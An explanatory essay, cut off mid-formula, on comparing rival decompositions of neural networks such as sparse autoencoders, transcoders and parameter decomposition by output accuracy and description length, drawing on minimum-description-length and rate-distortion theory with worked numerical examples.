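# Comparing rival decompositions of a neural network by accuracy and description length

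## Descriptions, bits and frontiers: the background

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. It usually begins with a decomposition, a way of splitting the network's activations or weights into parts, or units, that researchers can study separately. One network allows many decompositions, each with different kinds of units. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) notes that the best split is not obvious, because the most natural candidates (neurons, attention heads and whole layers) often fail to match single, interpretable computations.

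This makes rival explanations hard to compare. An explanation here means a decomposition plus a statement of which units are active on each input. Each method has its own standard of success, such as how few of its units are active at once, and using that standard means assuming that the method has the right kind of unit. A neutral comparison needs quantities that mean the same thing for every kind of unit. Two candidates are the share of the network's behavior that an explanation reproduces and the number of bits needed to state it.

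### Networks and their units

A network's weights are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed afterwards, most of them arranged in matrices. Its activations are the numbers it computes on a particular input, arranged in vectors. A weight matrix turns one activation vector into another, and simple nonlinear functions are applied between the matrices. A language model reads text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes a new set of activation vectors for each token. Much of this computation happens in MLP layers, which process each token's vector separately. The individual coordinates of the activation vector inside an MLP layer are its neurons, which are the oldest choice of unit for decomposing a network.

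A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, whose entries are called latents. Its encoder turns the vector into a long list of numbers, nearly all zero. Its decoder multiplies each nonzero number by the matching direction and adds the results. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) describe an SAE for GPT-2, a small language model whose activation vectors have 768 coordinates. The SAE has 25,000 latents, and its L0, the average number active per token, is about 65.

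A transcoder has the same sparse form as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so it can replace the layer. Its latents describe a step of computation, whereas an SAE's latents describe the contents of one vector. A cross-layer transcoder also writes to later layers.

Parameter decomposition splits the weights themselves. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

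W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

where each piece, a subcomponent, is the outer product of two vectors. A subcomponent measures how far the incoming activations point along v and writes a proportional amount along u. The aim is that few subcomponents matter on any one input. A separate network estimates each one's causal importance, a number from 0 to 1; at 0, removing the subcomponent should leave the output unchanged. This network is the selector of a parameter decomposition, the function that determines which units are active, and the encoder plays the same part in an SAE. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model of 67 million parameters into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of them ended up with any role, and an average token used 205.

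Having 65 latents against 205 subcomponents does not show that the SAE is simpler, because the SAE covers one vector in one model while the subcomponents cover 24 matrices in another. Even on the same model, the two counts would not be directly comparable, because a latent and a subcomponent hold different amounts of information. Bushnaq and colleagues prefer the explanation with fewer objects only on the assumption that the objects contain similar amounts of computational machinery. When they compared subcomponents with transcoder latents, they found no straightforward way to match the two and reported three different counts.

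Judging one method's units by another's does not solve the problem either. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) point out in *Weights Read and Write Features* that a weight matrix generally has many possible decompositions, and that the weights alone do not determine which one the network uses. They narrow the choice by tying each piece of weight to a feature found in the activations. This may well be a good way to train a decomposition, but it would be circular as a neutral test, because it takes activation features as the standard that weight pieces have to meet. They also show that a transcoder is a special case of their form of parameter decomposition, so the two families are less distinct than their names suggest.

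### Why improbable things cost more bits

A code assigns each possible message a string of 0s and 1s, called a codeword. The description length of a message is the length of its codeword. Information theorists normally require that no codeword be the beginning of another, so that a receiver can tell where each one ends. Suppose exactly one of four units is active on each input, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 meet this requirement and identify the active unit in 1.75 bits on average, compared with 2 bits for a fixed-length label.

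The requirement limits how short codewords can be. A codeword of length ℓ rules out every longer string that begins with it, which is a fraction 2^(−ℓ) of all long strings. No string is ruled out by two codewords, so these fractions add up to at most 1 (Kraft's inequality). Probabilities also add up to 1, and the average message is shortest when each codeword's fraction equals the probability p of its message. Setting 2^(−ℓ) = p gives ℓ = −log₂ p. An event of probability 1/8 takes 3 bits to encode, and picking one unit out of 1,024 equally likely ones takes 10. Where −log₂ p is not a whole number, rounding adds at most one bit to the whole message, and theorists ignore it.

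The sender and receiver must agree on a code before they see the data. Otherwise they could assign the codeword "1" to whatever string turned up. Grünwald (2004) shows in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that, with a code fixed in advance, the chance of shortening a run of fair coin tosses by more than 20 bits is below one in a million. A short description is therefore evidence of real regularity.

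### The two-part code

The minimum-description-length principle builds on this link between regularity and compression. Among a set of hypotheses about some data, it favors the one that compresses the data most. Its simplest form is the two-part code,

L(data) = L(model) + L(data given model).

The first term is the number of bits needed to state the model. The second is the number of additional bits a receiver who has the model needs to recover the data exactly. If the model assigns probabilities, the second term is −log₂ of the probability it assigns to the data.

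Suppose a sender wants to describe a 1,000-bit string that repeats 0001, except that five of its zeros have become ones. The model is a block for the receiver to repeat. The sender states the block's length in 10 bits and then the block itself. To correct the exceptions, the sender states how many there are, in another 10 bits, and then which set of positions they occupy. There are about 8.25 trillion ways to choose five positions out of 1,000, so specifying the set takes 43 bits.

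| Block to repeat | L(model) | L(data given model) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | about 824 | about 835 |
| 0001 | 14 | 53 | 67 |
| the whole string | 1,010 | 10 | 1,020 |

The block 0 is a short model that leaves 255 exceptions. The third model leaves none because it is a copy of the data. The middle model gives the shortest total description by a wide margin, and this result doesn't depend on a process printing 0001 having produced the string. Grünwald stresses that the principle's results have a clear meaning whether or not any of the candidate models is true. This makes the principle attractive for comparing decompositions of a network, because nobody knows the network's true parts or whether it has any.

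L(model) depends on an arbitrary choice of code. The sender and receiver could, for example, have agreed on a one-bit codeword for 0001. The problem is worse for neural networks because their weights are continuous numbers, and someone has to choose the precision at which to state them. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) notes that this choice shifts the balance between the two terms. Statisticians have developed codes that cover a whole family of models without stating any one member. These codes remove much of the arbitrariness, but they are little help to someone who wants to read the particular explanation.

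Methods also differ in what they treat as the data. Bushnaq and colleagues observe that sparse dictionary methods such as SAEs aim for short descriptions of a network's activations, while their own method aims for short descriptions of the weights in use on an input. They ultimately want a short description of the computation, and they regard the description length of those weights as a proxy for its length. Two explanations that compress different data have no common score. The natural choice for common data is the network's outputs, since every explanation of the whole network has to account for them. The codes for latents and for pieces of weight need separate treatment.

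### Tolerated error and the frontier

The two-part code recovers the data exactly. Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded, instead studies the fewest bits needed to keep the average error below a chosen limit. In the example above, a receiver who accepts five wrong bits in 1,000 needs only the 14 bits for the block 0001, and one who accepts 255 needs 11. Allowing errors saves bits even when the data has no pattern. No lossless code can compress fair coin tosses, but if 11 percent of them may be wrong, about half a bit per toss is enough for a long sequence.

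The frontier is the curve showing the smallest achievable error at each description length, measured in bits. One explanation dominates another if it is no worse in either error or length and better in at least one. In the table, the block 0001 with its exceptions listed dominates the copied string, because both reproduce everything but the block and exceptions take 67 bits instead of 1,020. Neither the 67-bit description with no errors nor the 14-bit description with five errors dominates the other, so the choice between them depends on how much error the user will accept.

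A common measure of error for a language model is the cross-entropy increase, or how much worse the network predicts the next token when the explanation replaces the original computation. The invented figures below give that increase in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) for three kinds of unit used to explain the same network.

| Description length (bits per token) | SAE latents | Subcomponents | Neurons |
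|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| 400 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 800 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 1,600 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Neurons do worse than latents and subcomponents at every length. Neither of the other two is better overall, because their curves cross somewhere between 400 and 800 bits. If the limit on the increase is 0.35, linear interpolation between the points suggests that latents need about 350 bits and subcomponents about 480. If the limit is 0.15, subcomponents need 800 bits, and latents exceed the limit even with 1,600.

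Researchers can only plot the explanations that their training procedures found, and a better one may exist at any length. A measured curve therefore shows that a certain accuracy is possible with a given number of bits, but not that no higher accuracy is possible. A kind of unit can look poor only because nobody has yet learned to train it well.

In ordinary statistics there is a good reason to minimize the sum of the two terms instead of fixing a tolerance. The data are noisy. A polynomial of high enough degree will pass through every point of a small sample, noise included, and then predict new points badly; the cost of stating its coefficients guards against that. A trained network is a different sort of object. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, point out that researchers have its complete description, with no measurement noise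 to model. Whatever an explanation leaves out is something that the network really does. They therefore separate the two terms: the user fixes the error that is acceptable and then looks for the shortest explanation within it. Ayonrinde and colleagues had defined the best SAE in the same way, as the one with the shortest description among those whose loss stays below a limit ε. Moving the limit up and down traces out the frontier. (The sum has further trouble with networks, which belongs with the question of a common scale.)

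Gauderis and colleagues apply their tolerance to every component that the explanation covers, as well as to the whole network. This is a sensible and stricter requirement within a single decomposition, but it makes rival decompositions hard to compare because their components differ. A limit on output error alone is weaker, but it is the same for every decomposition.

### Origins

The idea of measuring regularity by the length of a description goes back to the 1960s, when Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently studied the shortest computer program that prints a given string. No general procedure can find that program. Starting in 1978, Jorma Rissanen replaced programs with more limited codes whose lengths people can calculate, and this became the minimum-description-length principle. Chris Wallace and David Boulton had developed a closely related principle in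 1968.

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues brought the principle to neural networks in the early 1990s. In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, Hinton and van Camp imagined a sender who knows the inputs and the correct outputs and a receiver who knows only the inputs. The sender transmits the network's weights and then the corrections to its outputs. Weights that can be imprecise without harming the predictions take fewer bits to send, so their training method balanced the bits saved by making each weight less precise against the errors this causes.

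Autoencoders pose the problem in a form closer to today's. An autoencoder that copies its input reconstructs it perfectly but reveals nothing about it, so accuracy can't be the only goal. In *Developing Population Codes by Minimizing Description Length*, Zemel and Hinton (1993) trained hidden units to give a representation that had a short description and still allowed accurate reconstruction. In *Autoencoders, Minimum Description Length and Helmholtz Free Energy*, Hinton and Zemel then compared rival codes for the same data in bits. They used 200 images of smooth curves, each 8 by 12 pixels. A network with four groups of six hidden units, which picked one unit from each group, needed about 7 bits per image for the code and 18 for the remaining error. A network with all 24 units in one group, which picked a single unit, needed about 4 bits for the code and 36 for the error. The first network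 explained the data better despite its longer code, because its total was about 25 bits per image, compared with 40 for the second.

Hinton and Zemel left out the bits needed to state the weights, on the grounds that they become negligible with enough data, but 200 images were not enough. Each network had 24 × 96 = 2,304 weights from its hidden units to the pixels. Even at one bit per weight, these would have added about 11.5 bits per image, more than the length of either code. The ranking of the two networks holds only because they had the same number of these weights.

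## Measuring how much of the network an explanation reproduces

The frontier's two axes are description length, in bits, and error. The same explanation can have very different errors depending on what is measured. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a network can be interpreted only to some precision, under some measure of precision, and that the choice of measure depends on what the interpreter values. Comparing rival units also requires applying the same measure to all of them under the same conditions. Those conditions are what the explanation has to match, how much of the network it replaces, what happens to the units it leaves out, and which inputs the test uses.

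### Activations, output distributions and next-token loss

The easiest target is a hidden activation vector. If the network computes a and the explanation gives â, the squared error is ‖a − â‖². This error depends on the scale of the activations, so researchers usually divide it by a baseline error. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), a study of SAEs trained on GPT-2 and GPT-4, uses the error from always guessing the mean activation as its baseline. One minus the ratio of the two errors is the share of variance explained.

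An explanation can lower its squared error by matching large activations, whether or not the network uses them. Suppose one coordinate accounts for 99 percent of a vector's variance but later layers don't use it, while a second accounts for 1 percent and determines the next token. An explanation that copies only the first explains 99 percent of the variance but fails to reproduce the network's prediction. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, notes that SAEs with equal reconstruction error and sparsity can differ in which signals a linear readout can recover. Squared error can also be too strict. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that matching hidden activations perfectly would mean reproducing interference noise that has no bearing on performance. Their parameter decomposition, which was not trained to match hidden activations, had a squared error of 0.41 on them,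 compared with 0.33 for a version trained to match them.

The second target is the network's output, a probability distribution over possible next tokens. If the network's distribution is P and the explanation's is Q, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all tokens x. With logarithms to base 2, this is the average number of extra bits needed to encode tokens drawn from P with a code designed for Q. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. KL divergence rewards an explanation for reproducing everything the network predicts, including its mistakes. It gives little weight to tokens that the network considers very unlikely, and it ignores how the output came about.

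Next-token loss is −log of the probability given to the token that comes next in the text, averaged over many tokens. The cross-entropy increase is the explanation's loss minus the network's. It can be negative, because an explanation can predict the text better than the network does. In one of Bushnaq and colleagues' examples, the network gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost", while six subcomponents running without the rest give it 0.895. The loss on that token falls from 0.77 bits to 0.16, even though the explanation is far more confident than the network. The KL divergence treats this disagreement as error and is at least 0.46 bits.

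Both measures average log(P/Q), but KL divergence weights each token by the probability the network assigns to it, while the cross-entropy increase averages over the tokens that occur in the text. They agree when the network's predictions match the true frequencies in the text, but in practice they can differ. When Bushnaq and colleagues weakened inactive subcomponents at random, the loss rose by 0.13 nats, while a similar test that altered only some of the matrices at a time gave a KL divergence of 0.24. KL divergence is more suitable here because the aim is to explain the network, but many published comparisons report the cross-entropy increase.

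A cross-entropy increase of 0.42 nats per token equals 0.61 bits per token. With this increase, the probability that the explanation assigns to the correct token is, on geometric average, about 66 percent of the probability that the network assigns to it. Converting squared error to bits in this way requires an assumption about how the errors are distributed.

Percentage scores need more care because they depend on the formula and the baseline. A common score, "loss recovered", takes the loss with the replaced activations set to zero as the worst case, and measures how much of the gap between that and the original loss the explanation closes. The blog post *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) uses 2 minus the ratio of the explanation's loss to the network's, and warns that the two scores are not the same. For a network with a loss of 2.71 and an explanation with a loss of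 2.94, the blog's formula gives 92 percent. Loss recovered gives 97 percent if zeroing the activations raises the loss to 10, but 77 percent if it raises the loss only to 3.71. The raw increase in loss is safer to plot because it is 0.23 nats in every case.

### Replacing one layer or all of them

Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, which later layers read. An error in one layer's replacement can therefore affect every later layer. Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish three protocols for replacing MLP layers with transcoders:

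- The single-layer protocol replaces one MLP layer at a time and leaves the others as they were. The score is an average over layers.
- The clean-input protocol replaces all the MLP layers at once, but each encoder reads the residual stream that the original network computed.
- The error-propagating protocol also replaces all of them at once, and each encoder reads the modified residual stream, including errors from earlier replacements.

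A single-layer score is weak evidence about an explanation of the whole network, because most of the original network is still running. The clean-input protocol tests all the replacements together, but the original network has to run alongside them to supply their inputs. The error-propagating protocol is the only one in which the replacements work from their own earlier results. However, it rewards a later transcoder for correcting an earlier one's errors, which nothing in the original network does. A perfect copy of every layer would score about the same under all three protocols. But Bushnaq and colleagues found that transcoders trained under one protocol could do far worse under another, so a published score is hard to interpret unless the protocol is also reported.

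Parameter decomposition fits this scheme only partly. In the standard test, the reduced weight matrices act on activations that already contain errors, as in the error-propagating protocol. But the causal-importance network chooses the active subcomponents using input from an undisturbed run of the original network. It also processes the whole passage in both directions, so its choice at one token can depend on later tokens, which the language model can't use at that position. An SAE's encoder, by contrast, normally gets a single activation vector. A fair comparison therefore has to control the information each method can use to choose its active components, as well as what the test replaces.

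The explanations being compared also have to replace the same parts of the network, because any part a test leaves in place helps an explanation's accuracy without adding to its length. Bushnaq and colleagues' main test replaces all 24 matrices in the attention and MLP layers, while their comparison with transcoders covers only the four MLP layers.

### What happens to inactive units

An inactive latent adds nothing to an SAE's reconstruction. An inactive subcomponent is different. It is still a piece of the original weight matrix and would normally have some effect, so the test has to decide how much of it to keep. It does this with a mask, a multiplier from 0 to 1 for each subcomponent. Bushnaq and colleagues write the permitted masks as

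m = g + (1 − g)r,

where g is the causal importance and r is any number from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays at full strength. One with g = 0.4 can have a mask anywhere from 0.4 to 1, and one with g = 0 can have any mask at all.

Joint removal sets every inactive subcomponent's mask to 0. Random removal draws each r independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Adversarial removal uses an optimizer to find values of r that maximize the KL divergence. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues make the optimizer use the same values across a batch of inputs, which pushes it toward systematic flaws in the decomposition and away from effects specific to one input.

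Suppose one inactive subcomponent adds 5 to a token's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both completely leaves the score unchanged. Removing an independent random fraction of each shifts it by about 1.7 on average, and an adversary can shift it by 5 by removing only one. A test that always removes both together would let an explanation leave them out, although each one affects the score by itself.

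Random removal can be a milder test than joint removal, because an inactive subcomponent's mask averages one half, which leaves much of the original network switched on. If a description lists only the active units, its length should be paired with the accuracy of those units alone, which is the joint-removal score. Joint removal is also the only one of the three tests with a direct counterpart for SAEs, whose inactive latents contribute nothing that could be restored. Adversarial scores worsen quickly as the optimizer takes more steps, so they are more useful for checking whether to trust a decomposition than for comparing accuracy between families.

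### Which inputs the score covers

Every accuracy score is an average over some collection of inputs. A score on the text used to train an explanation may reflect only memorization. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a decomposition with a separate invented weight component for each training input, chosen to produce the right output on that input alone. It would be useless on anything other than the training text, despite a perfect score there. Testing on held-out text exposes this problem, but that text usually comes from the same source as the training text, so a good score does not guarantee accuracy on other kinds of text. The explanation may also be less accurate on passages longer than those tested. The GPT-4 experiments in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* used only 64 tokens of context.

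Averages also hide rare failures. If an explanation is wrong by 5 bits on one token in 10,000, its average error rises by only 0.0005 bits per token. Someone who wants to explain a rare behavior needs a separate score on inputs where it occurs.

The choice of inputs can change which explanation scores best. In the forum post *domain specific saes*, an SAE trained directly on a specialist domain and a general SAE fine-tuned on it recovered the most performance on that domain. A second SAE trained to capture what the general one had missed recovered less, but human raters in a blind test judged its features to be of higher quality. A comparison between latents and subcomponents should therefore train both methods on the same text, or the result may partly reflect the difference in data.

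If two features always occur together in natural text, testing on that text also cannot detect an explanation that confuses them. Changing one feature inside the network while leaving the other alone would reveal the confusion. Gauderis and colleagues therefore distinguish agreement on natural data from agreement under interventions, and they require the second for an explanation to count as causally faithful.

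### Pretraining compute recovered

It is hard to judge whether an increase of 0.23 nats is large. One way is to compare the explanation's loss with the network's loss during training. Pretraining compute recovered is the percentage of the training compute that the original network had used when its loss equaled the explanation's. A score of 10 percent means that the explanation predicts text only as well as the network did a tenth of the way through training.

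Bushnaq and colleagues report the measure for their decomposition of a 67-million-parameter model. Their figures leave out the small part of each weight matrix that the subcomponents do not cover. The two columns of increases below are calculated from their losses.

| What the test keeps | Loss (nats) | Increase (nats) | Increase (bits) | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original network | 2.71 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
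| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 26.9% |
| Only causal importance above 0 | 2.94 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 11.8% |
| Only causal importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 11.3% |
| Causal importances used as masks | 2.99 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 9.4% |
| Only causal importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 8.0% |

Keeping all subcomponents tests only whether they add up to the original weights, which they nearly do, and not whether the right ones were selected as active. The explanation with about 205 active subcomponents per token scores 11.8 percent. Random masks give a better result, probably because they leave so many inactive subcomponents partly on. Raising the cutoff from 0 to 0.1 worsens the result by only 0.01 nats, so subcomponents with very low causal importance contribute little. Each cutoff gives a different number of active subcomponents,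 so one decomposition can provide several points on a curve.

Near the end of training, the loss falls slowly, so a small difference in loss becomes a large difference in percentage. The last 17.6 percent of the computation lowered the loss by only 0.01 nats, while going from 8.0 to 11.8 percent lowered it by 0.08. "Only 12 percent recovered" therefore sounds worse than "0.33 bits per token lost", although both describe the same result.

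Bushnaq and colleagues found only one earlier figure to compare with theirs, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Replacing one layer's activations in GPT-4 with the output of an SAE with 16 million latents recovered 10 percent of the training compute. Bushnaq and colleagues consider their own 8 to 27 percent favorable by comparison, since they replaced the weights throughout a model. But the figures cannot rank the two kinds of unit. Each percentage depends on the network's loss curve, and these networks have very different curves. The small model trained on about 52 billion tokens, or some 780 per parameter, which is a long run for its size. If its curve was flatter than GPT-4's, the same rise in loss would mean a larger drop in the share of compute recovered. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison assumes similar efficiency in the two training runs. The tests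 also replaced different things, and the 27 percent comes from random masks, which the SAE test did not use.

### Matching outputs and matching steps

KL divergence, next-token loss and pretraining compute recovered all evaluate an explanation by its outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviorally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network. They distinguish this from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the explanation's intermediate activations at each layer to closely match the network's on a given distribution of data.

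Two ways of adding the whole numbers from 1 to n show why behavioral faithfulness does not imply explanatory faithfulness. For n = 4, one program keeps a running total: 1, 3, 6, 10. Another multiplies 4 by 5 to get 20, then halves it to get 10. The programs agree for every n, so comparing their outputs cannot distinguish them, but changing their intermediate values can. Adding 1 to the first program's running total partway through makes its answer 11, while adding 1 to the second program's 20 makes its answer 10.5. A person who explained the first program by the second would predict all its normal outputs correctly but mispredict the effect of changing an intermediate value.

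In a real network, transcoders that learn to correct one another's errors may produce a final output close to the original even when the steps leading to it are not. Gauderis and colleagues point out more generally that limiting input-output error, whether measured by squared error or KL divergence, guarantees only behavioral faithfulness. Matching every step exactly guarantees the right output, but when the match is only approximate, small errors can grow from layer to layer.

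For comparisons across families, output KL divergence under joint removal is a more practical accuracy axis than explanatory faithfulness, provided that the tests replace the same parts of the network. Explanatory faithfulness would not favor latents or subcomponents by definition, because the network's activations are the same whichever decomposition a researcher uses. But a distance between activations has the same problems as squared error, including the weight it gives to variation that the network does not use. It also treats each layer as one step of the computation, which layers often are not. Even with KL divergence as the accuracy axis, an explanation can dominate its rivals on the plot and still describe a different algorithm from the one the network runs.

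## Counting the bits in a sparse-autoencoder explanation

The frontier's other axis is length. Ayonrinde and colleagues measure the length of an SAE explanation by imagining a sender who communicates an activation vector to a receiver. The sender encodes the vector with the SAE and states which latents are active and how strongly. The receiver uses this message and the dictionary to rebuild an approximation of the vector. The sender also has to transmit the dictionary, but only once, so they treat its length per input as negligible for a large data set.

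### The cost of one input

In a dictionary of D latents, a fixed-length label for one latent takes log₂ D bits. A strength is a continuous number, which the sender rounds to one of 2^B levels and states in B bits. If L0 latents are active on an average input, the average message takes

L0 × (log₂ D + B) bits.

Suppose an SAE for GPT-2 has 16,384 latents, of which 50 are active on each token, and each active latent's strength takes 8 bits. Since 16,384 is 2^14, identifying each active latent takes 14 bits, so describing all 50 takes 50 × (14 + 8) = 1,100 bits per token. Sending GPT-2's 768 raw activations at 8 bits each would take 6,144 bits, more than five times as many.

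Ayonrinde and colleagues make the same comparison for the published GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65. They allow 7 bits for each latent's strength, which is never negative and so needs no sign bit, and get 1,405 bits per token. They also allow 7 bits for each raw activation and get 5,376 bits per token, although raw activations can be negative and need an eighth bit. They calculated both totals from the SAE's published size and did not measure how coarsely the latent strengths can be rounded before the error grows too large.

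They concede that the comparison is slightly unfair because the SAE explains only 93 percent of the variance, but the unfairness is larger than that suggests. According to rate-distortion theory, an ideal code can describe any vector, with 7 percent of its variance lost, in at most ½ log₂(1/0.07) ≈ 1.92 bits per coordinate. That is 1,473 bits for 768 coordinates, barely more than the SAE's 1,405. Most of the apparent compression therefore comes from allowing error, which a coarse description of the raw activations can also do.

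The simple formula also overstates the SAE's description length. It includes the bits needed to specify the order of the active latents, but the receiver computes the same sum in any order. Fifty latents have 50! possible orders, so leaving the order out saves log₂ 50! ≈ 214 bits. In the example with 16,384 latents, naming the active set then takes about 486 bits instead of 700, and the whole message takes about 886.

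A further saving comes from giving frequent latents short codewords. For each latent, the sender and receiver agree on the probability of every rounded strength, including zero. The average number of bits needed for that latent is the entropy of this distribution,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

and the length of the message is the sum of the entropies over all the latents. If all 16,384 latents are active equally often, this code takes about 490 bits for the active set, slightly more than 486 because the number of active latents can now vary. Suppose instead that 1,024 common latents account for 25 of the 50 active ones and the other 15,360 account for the rest. Announcing a common latent then takes 5.4 bits and announcing a rare one takes 9.3. With the small charge for latents that stay silent, the total for the active set falls to about 437 bits. Strengths become cheaper as well if some levels are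 more common than others, and a latent that is only ever on or off needs no bits for its strength.

### Why sparsity alone favors wider dictionaries

SAE researchers usually compare dictionaries by L0 and error, without accounting for the number of latents, so a dictionary can score better by adding latents. Suppose an input activates two orthogonal latents with strengths 3 and 4. Their sum is a vector of length 5, and a new latent in that direction can replace both with no loss of accuracy. L0 falls from 2 to 1, and the total strength, which many SAEs penalize in training, falls from 7 to 5. The same replacement works for every other input that activates more than one latent. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that, with no limit on width, a dictionary with one latent per data point is optimal under the total-strength penalty. Fewer latents are enough only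 where several data points lie in the same direction from a common center, or so close to the center that they need no latent.

Description length resists this growth because each doubling of the dictionary adds one bit to the label of every active latent. In the example, 32,768 latents would raise the cost per active latent from 22 bits to 23. Forty-eight active latents would then take 1,104 bits and 47 would take 1,081, so under the simple code the doubling pays only if fewer than 48 stay active. Wider dictionaries have to save more:

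| Latents in the dictionary | Bits per active latent | Most active latents within 1,100 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 22 | 50 |
| 32,768 | 23 | 47 |
| 65,536 | 24 | 45 |
| about 1 million | 28 | 39 |
| about 17 million | 32 | 34 |
| about 1 billion | 38 | 28 |

Description length penalizes wider dictionaries only mildly. Making the dictionary 65,536 times wider still shortens the description if it cuts the number of active latents by a little under half.

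Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that it still excludes the extreme case of one latent per input, which they put at 13,993 bits per token for GPT-2. They count every possible sequence of 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257 as an input, so identifying one takes 128 × log₂ 50,257 ≈ 1,999 bits. When a reader of the forum version could not reproduce the total, Ayonrinde and colleagues explained that they had multiplied 1,999 by the 7 bits for a strength. Their own formula adds the 7 bits, which gives 2,006, still more than 1,405 but by a much smaller margin.

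The argument also depends on having a latent for every possible sequence. A dictionary with one latent for each of a billion training tokens needs only 30 bits to label a latent, or 38 bits with its strength, so label length does not penalize memorizing a finite data set. Such a dictionary would fail on new text, however, and if its entries counted toward the description length, they would take as many bits as the raw activations, 6,144 per token. Ayonrinde and colleagues accept that their criterion cannot always rule out these solutions, because the outcome depends on the data set and the error limit.

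### Independent additivity

The shortest message is not always a useful explanation. A receiver who has a copy of GPT-2 can compute all its activations exactly from the text, which takes less than 16 bits per token. No SAE comes close to this combination of accuracy and short length, but the receiver would learn nothing, because the decoder would be the unexplained network.

Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore require independent additivity, which means that the explanation of several active latents together is approximately the sum of their separate explanations:

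e(z₁ + z₂ + …) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

The requirement exists because people can keep only so much in mind. A dictionary of 16,384 latents has 134 million pairs, and a reader could not learn a special rule for each. An SAE's linear decoder meets the requirement for vectors, because an active latent contributes its own direction whatever else is active. Raw activations meet it too, so the requirement does not by itself favor latents over neurons. It does exclude powerful nonlinear decoders, in which the meaning of one number can depend on all the others. It is also why the code adds up the entropies of single latents. A code that exploited correlations between latents would be shorter, but the receiver could no longer read each latent separately.

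Nonlinear decoders may allow much more compression than linear ones. de Andrade, Harell and Bajić (2026), in *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference*, split a language model with GPT-2's architecture in two and trained a neural codec to send the activations from one part to the other. After the third of the model's 12 blocks, 150 bits per token were enough to predict text as well as with uncompressed activations, which take 12,288 bits per token at 16 bits per number. The figure is only a rough guide, because their codec draws on earlier tokens, while an SAE codes each token alone, and because they appear to have trained the model along with the codec, which would make its activations easier to compress than those of the original GPT-2. It still shows that a short code for activations need not consist of readable parts, so description length can rank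 explanations only once some other requirement determines what counts as an explanation.

Explanations of latents as directions can add up even when explanations of them as causes of behavior do not. Suppose a neuron in a later layer outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 1, and zero otherwise, and two latents each contribute 0.6 to that input. Neither latent activates the neuron alone, but together they give it an output of 0.2. Ayonrinde and colleagues want latents to be understandable both as directions and as causes of behavior, but a linear decoder guarantees only that the explanations as directions add up.

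### Split and nested features

Larger dictionaries tend to replace one latent with several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. Some splits draw a useful distinction, as when separate latents for quantifiers and for category theory replace a single latent for mathematical terms. Others only lower L0. Ayonrinde and colleagues cite a model with dozens of latents for the letter P in different contexts.

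Their toy model has two features, A and B, each present or absent. One dictionary has a latent for each feature and activates both when the features occur together. Another has three latents that are never active together: one for A without B, one for B without A, and one for both. The two dictionaries reconstruct the data equally well. The figures below are for features that each occur on 10 percent of inputs.

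| Inputs with both features | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (as expected by chance) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 2.5% | 0.20 | 0.175 | 0.938 | 0.937 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.938 | 0.859 |

Splitting lowers L0 in every row, but it shortens the description only when the features occur together at least about two and a half times as often as they would by chance. This fits the intuition that a combination should get its own latent only if it is common enough.

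The preference comes entirely from coding the latents separately. Each set of latents determines the other, so a code that used all the correlations would give both dictionaries the same length in each row, 0.938 bits in the top and 0.848 in the bottom. Description length therefore gives someone who rejects independent additivity no reason to prefer either dictionary.

An SAE may also give a latent to a frequent combination of concepts rather than to the individual concepts. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, trained SAEs on artificial data with 20 known concepts packed into six dimensions. Forcing each latent to match a single concept raised the error, the number of active latents, or both. The SAEs with the best trade-off between the two had latents that mixed concepts, especially concepts that tended to occur together.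 Mencattini and colleagues measure length by L0 and leave labels out, so the effect could be a different size in bits. But the incentive is the same as in the bottom row of the table, so a short, accurate explanation may have latents that do not correspond to single concepts.

Nested features raise a similar issue. All birds are animals, so an ordinary SAE tends to learn a latent for birds and another for animals other than birds. A hierarchical code would state whether an animal is present and, only if so, whether it is a bird. Writing p(A) for the probability of an animal and p(B) for that of a bird, the two lengths are

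separate latents: H(p(A) − p(B)) + H(p(B))

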